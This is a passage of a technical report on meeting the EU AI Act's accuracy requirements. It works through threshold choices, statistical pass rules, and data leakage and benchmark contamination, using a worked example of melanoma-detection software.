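Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that, to reach such a rule, a provider must choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each of these technical choices also involves a judgement about which harms are acceptable.

Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open. In its request for standards, the Commission explains that "accuracy" means the system's capability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of correct answers. That share would be a poor metric for the lesion software. In family practices, where 1% of lesions are melanomas, a program that cleared every patient would be right 99% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the lesion software. The program would score higher because the metric counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral equally.

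To balance the two errors, the provider has to decide how much worse one is than the other. Suppose it lowers the risk score at which the software refers a patient, so that sensitivity rises from 95% to 98% and specificity falls from 85% to 75%. In 10,000 visits to family practices, the software would then miss three fewer melanomas and refer 990 more people with benign lesions. The change is worthwhile only if one missed melanoma is worse than 330 unnecessary referrals. In the test set, where 10% of lesions are melanomas, the break-even figure would be 30. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people reject any such exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service. But the provider has to choose a risk score for referral, and any choice implies an exchange rate.

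A combined score hides this judgement. The F1 score, for example, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of referred patients who have the disease). For the lesion software it is 0.58 in the test set but 0.11 in family practices, although sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A threshold for F1 would therefore depend heavily on how common melanoma is. Reporting the metrics separately lets an assessor see the balance between them, but the provider then needs a threshold for each.

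To measure the metrics, the provider has to choose the test data and decide how to treat uncertainty. If the provider simply compares the measured sensitivity with 90%, software that really misses 12% of melanomas would pass a test with 200 melanomas about 23% of the time by luck. Under the 11-miss rule it would pass less than 1% of the time, but good software would fail more often. The choice of rule therefore determines how much of the risk from an unlucky sample falls on patients rather than the provider.

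### Where the threshold can come from

The fourth choice is the most visible because Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to prescribe procedures and let providers choose the number. A provider can look for that number in four places.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes the average accuracy of the people who now do the task as the minimum for a high-risk system. If a better conventional system is in common use, its accuracy becomes the minimum. A provider could still sell a system that falls short, but would have to prove that its benefits to society outweigh the risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.

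The proposal is sensible, because patients should not be worse off than without the software. But the provider can apply it only after making the earlier choices. Suppose family doctors detect 80% of melanomas and clear 95% of benign lesions. On the test set's mix of lesions, the doctors would be right 93.5% of the time and the software 86%, but the software would miss far fewer melanomas.

The provider also has to decide whose performance to compare the system's with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a family doctor might not need to perform as well. They also mention an argument that the standard should be higher than human performance because people may find it harder to contest a machine's decision. Schnurr rejects a similar argument as a general rule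 because the Act's recitals refer to the state of the art, not to an improvement on it.

**Risk analysis.** The provider can derive the threshold from the errors it can tolerate, as Nessler and colleagues recommend. Their approach gave a minimum sensitivity of 90% for at most one missed melanoma in ten. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a similar threshold for software that gives physicians trained in skin cancer extra information about a lesion. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), requires a sensitivity above 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread), "or a clinically justified alternative".

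The FDA's order has no force in Europe, and its 90% threshold may be too low for the lesion software, which clears patients who may have been seen only by a nurse. The agency's advisory panel said thresholds should depend on the type of lesion and the user, and should be higher for software that works alone than for software that assists a specialist. The panel also wanted thresholds to reflect the harm of false alarms, including their psychological effects. Most members thought the FDA needed more information about real-world use before it could set such requirements. The agency disagreed, partly because the devices only assist a physician.

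**The state of the art.** If comparable AI products already exist, Schnurr would include them in the comparison, but only at a level of accuracy that has been established for a reasonable period and isn't exceptional. Otherwise one outstanding product could immediately make all its competitors unlawful. He doesn't define a "reasonable period", but expects it to vary with the lifetime of products in the field. If nobody has done the task before, there is no state of the art, and Schnurr suggests that accuracy should be high enough to avoid causing risks to users, judged case by case. Almost any system that makes errors causes some risk, so this standard again requires a risk analysis.

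**A declared baseline less a tolerated loss.** Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn parts of the Act into automatic checks that run before each release of a system. For robustness, they derive the threshold from a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the lesion provider claimed 95%, tolerated a loss of three percentage points and had a floor of 90%, the threshold would be 92%. Paul and Nandy wrote the formula for generative systems under attack, but it works for any rate, including drops in performance on corrupted test data.

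The check is useful mainly because it records each number with its source, so an assessor can dispute the number. But a provider that claims less gets a lower threshold, limited only by the floor. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the floor and the tolerated loss currently rest on expert judgement. Their check also compares the measured rate directly with the threshold, without allowing for the size of the test set.

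The sources could give the lesion provider quite different thresholds for sensitivity. The figures below are invented.

| Source | Possible threshold | What remains arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Human practice | 80%, the rate among family doctors | Which doctors count, and who measured them |
| Risk analysis | 90%, at most one miss in ten | How much harm is tolerable |
| State of the art | 93%, the level of established products | Which products count, and after how long on sale |
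| Baseline less a loss | 92%, a claim of 95% less three points | The provider's own claim, the loss and the floor |

Risk analysis is the best starting point for setting a threshold, because it begins with what happens to patients. Comparing the software with how well people do the same task is a useful check. If the software does worse than the people it replaces, the provider needs a special justification, even if the result meets the risk-based threshold.

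### From a threshold to a pass rule

The lesion provider settles on 90%. To allow for chance, it can calculate a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Its lower end, *p*, is the sensitivity at which a result of 190 or more out of 200 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

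Σ C(200, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(200 − *k*) = 0.025, summing over *k* = 190 to 200

Here C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* melanomas from 200. The upper end is the sensitivity at which a result of 190 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If the provider repeated the test many times with new patients, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

With 190 of 200 detected, the interval runs from about 91.0% to 97.6%, so the software passes because the whole interval is above 90%. With 95 of 100 detected, the rate is still 95%, but the interval runs from about 88.7% to 98.4% and the software fails. The software would also fail with 190 of 200 if the threshold were 92% or 93%, so the outcome can depend on where the threshold comes from.

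Before it collects any data, the provider can calculate the largest permitted number of misses and how often good software would pass.

| Melanomas in the test | Most misses allowed | Lowest sensitivity that passes | Chance of passing if the true sensitivity is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 96.0% | 44% |
| 200 | 11 | 94.5% | 70% |
| 300 | 19 | 93.7% | 88% |
| 400 | 28 | 93.0% | 97% |

With 200 melanomas, software that really detects 95% would therefore fail three times in ten. To avoid this, a provider needs more melanomas or better software. The provider should use a calculation like this one to choose the size of the test set, and should base it on the number of melanomas, because the 1,800 benign lesions don't make the sensitivity estimate more precise. They do give specificity a narrow interval, from about 83.3% to 86.6%.

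The provider also has to choose a confidence level. A 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and only the lower end matters for this claim. If the provider accepted a 5% chance of error at the lower end, it could allow 12 misses in 200 instead of 11. Both conventions are common, so the provider should state before the test which one it will use.

### Rare failures and the zero-failure rule

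For some failures the tolerable rate is so low that the provider hopes to see none in the test. Suppose the lesion software must reject photographs of lesions under nails, and the provider wants to show that it wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of them. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The provider needs this chance to be at most 5% when *f* is 1%:

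0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The provider therefore needs 299 photographs without a failure if it accepts a 5% chance of error, or 368 if it accepts 2.5%. With a 5% chance of error, *n* cases without a failure support a failure rate below roughly 3/*n*.

The provider needs 473 photographs if it wants to allow for one failure. It has to choose between the two plans before testing. Suppose it planned for 299, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473. The chance of wrongly passing software with a failure rate of 1% would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, because the software would have had two opportunities to pass.

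European law already contains a zero-failure rule for another diagnostic product. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) requires laboratory tests for HIV antibodies to identify all of at least 400 specimens with HIV-1, the more common type of the virus, and all of at least 100 with HIV-2. If the 400 were a random sample, a perfect score would support a miss rate below 0.75%. But manufacturers have to include a range of subtypes and stages of infection, so the sample is not random and the figure is only a rough guide.

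The rule is demanding, because even a test that detects 99.9% of infections would fail about 39% of the time with the minimum of 500 specimens. For specificity, the same regulation requires at least 99.5% on at least 5,000 blood donors. A test meets this requirement if its measured specificity reaches the threshold, and the large minimum sample keeps the uncertainty small. Legislators can therefore set sample sizes and pass rules for a specific product, but the AI Act does neither.

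### Hoeffding's bound

The exact interval works only for results that are either right or wrong. Some systems get partial credit, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of a summary. For an average of *n* independent scores in that range, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance that the measured average exceeds the true one by *t* or more:

P(measured − true ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²)

If the provider allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, the margin is *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 200 melanomas that is 9.6 percentage points, so a measured sensitivity of 95% would support only a claim of at least 85.4%. To reduce the margin to five points, the provider would need 738 melanomas.

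Hoeffding's bound needs more data because it has to hold for every possible pattern of scores, including the most variable one, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1. Results that are right 95% of the time have about a fifth of that variance, which the exact interval takes into account. The gap is largest for rare failures. To support a failure rate below 1% with no failures observed, Hoeffding's bound needs 14,979 cases, while the exact interval needs 299. A provider with right-or-wrong results should therefore use the exact interval.

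### Several photographs per patient

Both methods assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 melanoma photographs came from only 50 patients, four of each patient's lesion. If the software misses the melanoma in one photograph, it will probably miss it in the other three, so the four contain less information than photographs of four different patients.

The correction divides the number of photographs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of photographs per patient and ρ measures how similar the results are for photographs of the same patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 200 photographs carry as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval for 76 of 80, which is also 95%, begins at 87.7%, so the software fails.

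Patients from the same clinic can cause the same problem, because they share a camera and an operator. If ten clinics each supplied 20 patients with melanoma, even a ρ of 0.05 would make those 200 patients equivalent to about 103 independent ones.

The provider can also use bootstrapping, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe as the most common way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning. A computer draws many new test sets from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and records how much the result varies. It must draw all of a patient's or clinic's photographs together, because drawing them one by one would again treat them as independent. Bootstrapping is no use if the test had no failures, since every new test set would also have none and the interval would have zero width.

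### Errors in the reference labels

A sensitivity of 95% means that the software's output matched the reference label (the diagnosis that the provider treats as correct) for 95% of the lesions labelled melanoma. Some labels will be wrong. The FDA's panel generally advised using histology, which means examining tissue under a microscope, as the reference. Some members would have accepted expert consensus for certain benign lesions, to spare patients an unnecessary biopsy.

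If label errors have nothing to do with the software's errors, they usually make good software look worse. Suppose the true sensitivity is 95% and the true specificity 85%, but 5% of the lesions labelled melanoma are really benign. The measured sensitivity would be 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 15% = 91%. If the provider knows the share of correct labels, *v*, it can reverse the calculation:

true sensitivity = (measured sensitivity − (1 − *v*)(1 − specificity)) / *v*

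Lesions that mislead the doctor and the software in the same way are more dangerous. Suppose 18 of the 1,800 lesions labelled benign are melanomas that looked harmless, so nobody took a biopsy and the software cleared them too. The true sensitivity would be 190 out of 218, or 87%. Errors in 1% of the benign labels would have turned a fail into a pass, and the formula above would not reveal it.

A natural remedy is to recheck every case where the software and the label disagree. The Commission's regulation on HIV tests requires manufacturers to resolve such discrepancies as far as possible, for instance by using another method or following up the patient. For the lesion software, rechecking is useful but one-sided, because it can remove label errors that counted against the software but misses errors that the software and the label share.

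The provider should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases in which they agree. It could follow up 300 of the 1,530 benign lesions that the software cleared. If three turned out to be melanomas, it could expect about 15 among all 1,530, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 190 out of 215, or 88%. If it found none, the zero-failure rule would support a rate below about 1%, so there could still be nearly 15 melanomas among the 1,530. To support a claim of 90% sensitivity, the provider would have to follow up more than 300 lesions.

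### Many metrics at once

Each additional test gives the provider another chance to pass by luck. If it tests five independent metrics that are all exactly at their thresholds, each with a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 12%. Whether the provider should correct for this depends on what it is claiming.

If the software must pass on every metric, the provider doesn't need to correct for multiple testing to guard against false approval. Software whose true sensitivity is too low still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing on sensitivity, however it performs on the other metrics. But good software is more likely to be rejected, because it can fail on any one metric.

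If the provider can advertise whichever metrics came out well, it does need to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by that number. With five metrics, 2.5% becomes 0.5%, and the limit falls from 11 missed melanomas in 200 to nine, so a system that detected 190 would no longer pass. The Holm correction, which Paul and Nandy use in their tests for bias, gives the same protection but fails good systems less often. It applies the Bonferroni limit to the strongest result, then a progressively looser limit to each of the next strongest, until one fails. The same problem arises when a provider picks the best of many models or reports separate results for many small groups of patients.

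### AESIA's advice on statistical significance

In its guide to accuracy, the Spanish agency AESIA (2025) advises providers to accompany their metrics with tests of statistical significance, and to choose each test according to the distribution of the data and whether the cases depend on each other. It lists about ten tests, including Student's paired t-test, Fisher's exact test and McNemar's test. For multiple comparisons it names the Bonferroni correction and control of the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling the false discovery rate suits exploratory work better than deciding whether to release a product, because it allows some false passes by design.

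AESIA's worked example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The provider groups its test data by professional sector and finds that the results may not follow a normal distribution. It therefore uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume normality, to compare successive versions of the system or candidate models.

The advice on checking assumptions is sound, but most of the listed tests are for detecting a difference between two or more sets of results. Two versions of the lesion software could differ significantly even if both miss too many melanomas. A conformity assessment usually has to show that one system meets a threshold, and AESIA's section on significance doesn't give a rule for deciding whether it does or a sample size for testing it.

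The tests are more relevant when the threshold is human performance, but a provider can easily misread them. Suppose a dermatologist and the software examine the same 200 melanomas. The software detects 12 that the dermatologist misses, and the dermatologist detects five that the software misses. McNemar's test uses only these 17 disagreements and gives a *p*-value of 0.14, so the difference isn't significant. This does not show that the two are equally good, because with a very small test set almost no difference would be significant. The provider should instead decide beforehand how much worse than the dermatologist the software may be, say three percentage points, and calculate an interval for the difference. In this example the interval runs from about 0.5 points worse to 7.5 points better, so the software passes.

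## Keeping information about test cases out of development

The rule of at most 11 misses in 200 melanomas works only if no information about the test patients reached the lesion software during development. Such leakage usually makes a system look better than it is, and it can happen even if nobody copies a test photograph into the training data.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathers 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews came from 17 fields, and every one reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

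Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The two looked for reviews that had found errors, so their count doesn't give the share of all machine-learning papers with leakage. They also reanalysed studies of civil war in which complex models seemed to predict far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

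### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A provider that collects photographs from several archives will often get the same picture twice, perhaps with one copy cropped or saved at a lower resolution. A random split can then put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, where the system can get it right by having memorized the training copy.

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used it to turn every image into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures got similar lists. For each test image they found the closest training image, then inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest and stopping after 20 pairs in a row showed different pictures.

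Barz and Denzler found that 3.25% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set or, in a few cases, elsewhere in the test set. One standard classifier got 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set wrong, but only 2.9% of the test images with a duplicate in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, which reassured researchers comparing them, but a provider that has to declare an accuracy level needs the level itself to be right.

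The size of the error depends on two things:

inflation = share of leaked cases × (accuracy on leaked cases − accuracy on clean cases)

Duplicates therefore do little harm if they are rare, or if the system does almost as well on new cases. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a paper on a much larger pretrained image model, reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely affected the results, which may be for one of these reasons. The provider can't know in advance whether its own duplicates are harmless, so it has to search for them.

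Software can't do the whole search for duplicate images. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, ran the same similarity program on two public archives of skin images. In Fitzpatrick17k, a set of ordinary photographs from online atlases, 1,425 pairs scored above 0.95 for similarity, and a reviewer confirmed 98% of them as duplicates. In HAM10000, a set of magnified images of pigmented lesions, the 1,000 most similar pairs included only 18 duplicates that the archive's records had missed. Many of the others were different lesions that looked alike. A similarity cut-off that works for one kind of image can fail for another, so a person has to check the pairs near the cut-off.

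### The same person, device or site on both sides

If one photograph of a patient is in the training set and a different one is in the test set, they can leak almost as much information as two copies of the same photograph. The system may learn to recognise the patient's skin, or the mole itself, and repeat the diagnosis from the training data.

HAM10000 has 10,015 images of only 7,470 skin lesions. DermaMNIST, a popular benchmark derived from it, splits the data by image rather than by lesion. Abhishek and colleagues found 641 lesions with images in both the training and test data. Accuracy was higher on their corrected version than on the original, but the correction also enlarged the training set and changed which lesions were in the test set, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the overlap.

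*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) measured how much test scores rise when images from the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. The data were 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Albzour trained the same simple classifiers twice, once with the images split at random and once with all of each person's images in either the training set or the test set. The random split raised the area under the curve by about 0.04. These classifiers used fixed image features and had little capacity to memorise individual patients, so the increase might be larger for a neural network trained on the images themselves.

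Much smaller effects can decide whether a product passes. Suppose that 60 of the 200 melanomas in the lesion test come from patients who also have photographs in the training set, perhaps from an earlier visit, and that the software detects all 60.

| Test melanomas | Number | Detected | Sensitivity | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 190 | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Patients also in training | 60 | 60 | 100% | 94.0% |
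| New patients | 140 | 130 | 92.9% | 87.3% |

The leak raised the measured sensitivity by only 2.1 percentage points, but that was enough to turn a fail into a pass. The provider has to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the lower limit of the exact interval for new patients is well below that. With 140 melanomas, the software could miss at most six and still pass, but it missed ten.

The provider should remove all 60 overlapping patients, whatever their results, because small samples can easily hide the effect of the overlap. Even the pattern here, with all ten misses among the new patients, would occur 2.6% of the time if the overlap had no effect. The provider should then find 60 new patients with melanoma, because with only 140 melanomas, software with a true detection rate of 95% would pass 45% of the time.

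To prevent this, the provider puts all of a patient's photographs in one group and assigns whole groups to training, validation or testing. *Less Is More* (2026), which also uses HAM10000, found 765 lesions in more than one part of an existing split and made a new split by lesion. Splitting by lesion can still put two moles from the same patient in different parts. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) describes a better rule of grouping by patient where the records identify the patient and by lesion where they don't. A patient who visits two clinics may have two identifiers, so the provider still needs the duplicate search.

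Devices and sites are harder to deal with. Each hospital has its own cameras, lighting and habits, and a system can learn to recognise them. If one hospital supplied most of the melanomas, recognising its camera would help the system guess the diagnosis. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined collections of microscope slides used to train and test pathology AI. In one, WSI-VQA, the training and test parts shared no patients, but every test patient came from a hospital that had also supplied training patients. The provider can check for this problem by training a simple classifier to identify the hospital from the features the system uses. The paper cites earlier work on tissue images in which such a classifier reached an area under the curve of up to 0.998.

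Zhang and colleagues treat any hospital shared between training and test data as leakage. That is right for a claim about new hospitals, but too strict for software that a hospital builds for its own use. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition covers both cases because it counts dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. The lesion provider wants to sell to practices across three countries. Most of those practices supplied no training data, so the provider can't base its claim on a test at the practices that did.

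### Later data used to predict earlier events

When a system makes forecasts, a random split can put information about the future into its training data. Suppose a bank trains a credit model on randomly chosen loans from 2020 to 2025 and tests it on the remaining loans from the same years. If defaults rose sharply in 2023, the model will have learned this from other borrowers before it is tested on the 2023 loans, but in use it will have no data on the next year's defaults.

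The remedy is to choose a cut-off date, train only on outcomes known by then, and test on loans made afterwards. The provider can check the dates with a few lines of code, but later information within a loan's record is harder to spot. A field such as "missed payments" may hold today's total, including payments missed after the bank approved the loan. The provider needs each record as it stood on the day of the decision. If the database overwrites old values, the provider may have to collect new data.

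The lesion software classifies a lesion as it is now, so the order of the photographs matters less. It would matter if the provider added a feature that predicts which moles will become cancerous.

### Data preparation before the split

Developers usually process their data before training, and leakage occurs if they process the training and test cases together. *Scaling* is the mildest example. An engineer might even out brightness by subtracting the average brightness of all 10,000 photographs, including the 2,000 test photographs. Leaving out the test photographs would hardly change the average, so the effect is normally small.

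*Feature selection*, the choice of which measurements the system will use, can distort the test result much more if it uses the test cases. Suppose a provider has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 measurements that are no better than coin tosses. The best measurement will match the diagnosis in about 66 patients by luck. If the provider picks that measurement using all 100 patients and then tests it on 30 of them, it can expect an accuracy of about 66%, although the accuracy on new patients would be about 50%.

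*Oversampling* here means copying rare cases so that the system sees more of them in training. If the lesion provider made ten copies of each melanoma and then put a random fifth of all images in the test set, almost every test melanoma would have a copy in training. *REFORMS*, Princeton University's recommendations for machine-learning research, cites a review that found leakage in 21 of 24 papers on predicting premature birth. According to the review's title, over-sampling led to overly optimistic results.

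The provider can prevent all three problems by separating the test data first. It then calculates averages, chooses features and makes copies using only the training data, and applies the same averages and features to the test data. *Less Is More* follows this order, and generates extra versions of rare lesions only for training. To check, the provider can delete the test data, rerun the preparation and compare the averages, selected features and generated images with the originals. Any difference that random settings don't explain means the test data influenced the preparation.

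### Inputs that encode the answer

Sometimes an input reveals the outcome a model is meant to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure using blood-pressure medication, which patients were taking because a doctor had already diagnosed the condition. The original evaluation of the Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness, because it counted warnings that came after a clinician had begun treatment.

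Suppose dermatologists draw an ink circle around lesions they intend to remove, and the archive contains photographs taken afterwards. The lesion software could learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma. Splitting the data by patient wouldn't help, because the ink would appear in both training and test photographs. The test result would look excellent but would overstate how well the software works in family practices, where nurses don't draw circles.

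The provider can test for this by covering the lesion in every photograph, then training and testing a classifier on what remains. If the classifier still separates melanomas from benign lesions well, something outside the lesion reveals the diagnosis. The provider should also test whether a classifier can predict the diagnosis from file names, image sizes or any other information the software receives. Some of these clues may be legitimate, so somebody who knows the clinic has to judge each one. Sun-damaged skin around a lesion, for example, is a real risk factor and will still be visible when the software is in use. The best protection is a list of all inputs that records who creates each one and whether it exists when the software must produce a result.

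### Developers who have seen the test cases

Developers can also carry information from the test set into training. Suppose an engineer looks at the ten missed melanomas, notices that four are pink rather than brown, and adds pink melanomas to the training set. None of the test photographs were added, but the next version will do better on those four because of what the engineer saw in the test. The change may be a real improvement, and the provider should keep it, but measuring how much it helped requires new patients.

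According to Abhishek and colleagues, the developers of the original Fitzpatrick17k classifiers had no separate test set and used the same images to choose when to stop training and to report their final results. Under the AI Act's definitions, those images were validation data, so the results could not count as an independent evaluation.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction contests an outside party holds the test data, whereas most researchers have access to the entire data set while they build the model. A provider can copy the contests by giving the test cases to somebody outside the development team, who runs the finished system and returns only the overall results. Albzour's study used the final test set once, after all decisions about settings had been made. Reusing a test set causes problems even when nobody looks at individual cases.

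An assessor will want evidence that the provider followed these rules. *Less Is More* records its split in a file and publishes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recorded split. If the lesion provider gave its notified body such a code before training, it could later prove that it hadn't swapped any patients. The code can't show whether anyone looked at the photographs, so the provider also needs a log of who opened them.

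### Contamination in general-purpose models

All these checks require access to the training data. Many providers now start from a general-purpose model that another company trained on billions of images or pages of text, and they may not know which ones. If the lesion provider tested on HAM10000, which anyone can download, the supplier of its base model might already have trained on those images and their diagnoses.

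In their audit, Zhang and colleagues found that the training part of WSI-Bench contains every patient in the WSI-VQA test set, even though WSI-VQA's own training and test parts share no patients. A developer who trained on WSI-Bench and tested on WSI-VQA would therefore be testing on no new patients. The researchers could detect this overlap because both collections are public and use the same patient codes. They couldn't check the data used earlier to train the underlying image models, because the companies and laboratories that build those models usually don't publish it.

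A provider can keep test cases out of its own training and still start from a model that was trained on them. *DermoGPT* (2026), which describes a dermatology model that handles images and text, reports splitting its data by patient and excluding five public data sets from training. If a developer starts from someone else's model, such exclusions don't cover the data already used to train that model.

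Outsiders can check for contamination by writing new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI, a training data company, tested language models on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and on GSM1k, a new set they wrote to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. If the new problems had been harder, the leading models should have done worse too, so memory of the public set is the more likely explanation.

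A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create it, said it was no longer a useful measure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can correct an old score by subtracting a fixed amount.

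Some statistical methods are designed to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. Membership inference, for example, relies on a language model's tendency to assign a higher probability to text it has seen before. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that such methods were barely better than guessing in most of their experiments. A method that performs at that level and wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts will catch little more than 5% of seen ones, so its failure to flag a test case is almost no evidence that the model has not seen it.

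*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions to detect whether a model was trained on a test set. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the published order and to, say, 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the test set, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to get the highest probability, so the published order has a 1% chance of coming first. The rate of false alarms is therefore known, but the rate of missed contamination isn't. The method can fail if the supplier shuffled the questions before training, and it can't be used if the supplier doesn't reveal the model's probabilities.

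Neither method can establish that a test set is clean, so the provider's best evidence is the origin of the cases. The lesion provider can record the version of the base model and the date its training data ends, then test on patients whose lesions nobody had photographed before that date. It also has to keep the photographs off the internet and away from any online service that might use them for training. If the supplier updates the model, the provider has to check the dates again. A model that can search the web needs a further precaution, since it could look up an answer published after its training ended.

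A recent date doesn't always mean that a test case is new to the model. A job application written last week may reuse paragraphs from a CV that has been online for years. Recent cases can also differ from old ones for reasons unrelated to contamination, such as a new camera, so a lower score on recent cases doesn't prove that the model had memorised the old ones. Small differences are also hard to detect. If the software caught 95% of 200 old melanomas and 92% of 200 new ones, the margin of error on that three-point difference would be nearly five points. The difficulty of comparing old and new cases matters little for the conformity assessment, because the provider can judge the software on the new cases alone.

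### "Semantic independence" in the draft standards

The future European standard on data sets, prEN 18284, is likely to address leakage under the name "semantic independence". James Davenport, who leads the responsible working group, outlined the draft of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Section 11 of the draft covers the use of data sets in AI, "especially semantic independence of testing data". The outline doesn't define the term or give a test for it. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ongoing projects are confidential and each European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption.

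The closest public wording is in the ISO/IEC draft on the robustness of neural networks, which recommends taking care, "as far as is reasonably practical", that the content of test sets is semantically independent of the training sets. The draft uses "should" here, which marks a recommendation in ISO documents, and "shall" for its requirements. It doesn't define the phrase either.

"Semantic" presumably means that the content has to be independent, not just the files. Two photographs of one mole are different files with the same content, as are a question and its paraphrase. Test cases must still be allowed to resemble training cases, because all melanomas share features and a representative test needs typical melanomas. A workable reading is that no test case should depict the same patient, lesion or event as a training case, or be a reworked version of one.

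American regulators have been more specific. A post on a forum for regulatory specialists, *references for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*, quotes the FDA's principle that medical device developers should consider and address all potential sources of dependence between training and test data, including the patient, how the data were acquired and the site. Until the European text is available, the lesion provider could use those three as headings in its technical documentation and state under each what the training and test data share, how it checked, and why any remaining overlap doesn't affect its claim.

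## Reusing a test set and relying on public benchmarks

Reusing a test set can make its scores misleading, even if none of its cases enter training. Developers learn a little about those particular cases from each score, and they use what they learn to decide which version to keep and what to change next. As a result, the test score can rise faster than performance on new patients, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

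### Twenty models and one test set

Suppose the lesion provider trains twenty candidate models, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, scores them on the same 200 melanomas and keeps the best. The models miss 20 melanomas on average, with a standard deviation of about four due to chance. If they make their errors independently, the best model will miss only 12 or 13. Its measured sensitivity will be about 94%, although its true sensitivity is still 90%.

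The size of the error follows from a short formula:

expected best score ≈ *p* + *c* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true sensitivity, *n* is the number of melanomas, and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. The factor *c* is the average value of the largest of several draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for twenty draws. Models trained on the same photographs tend to miss the same difficult lesions, which raises ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the best score would be only about 92%.

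With independent errors, the number of candidates makes a large difference:

| Candidates, all with a true sensitivity of 90% | Average score of the best | Chance that at least one passes the 11-miss rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 8% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 29% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 82% |

The provider can correct for this if it fixes the list of candidates before it sees any scores. For twenty models, the Bonferroni correction lowers the number of misses allowed from 11 to 7. But a model that really detects 95% of melanomas would then pass only 21% of the time, instead of 70%.

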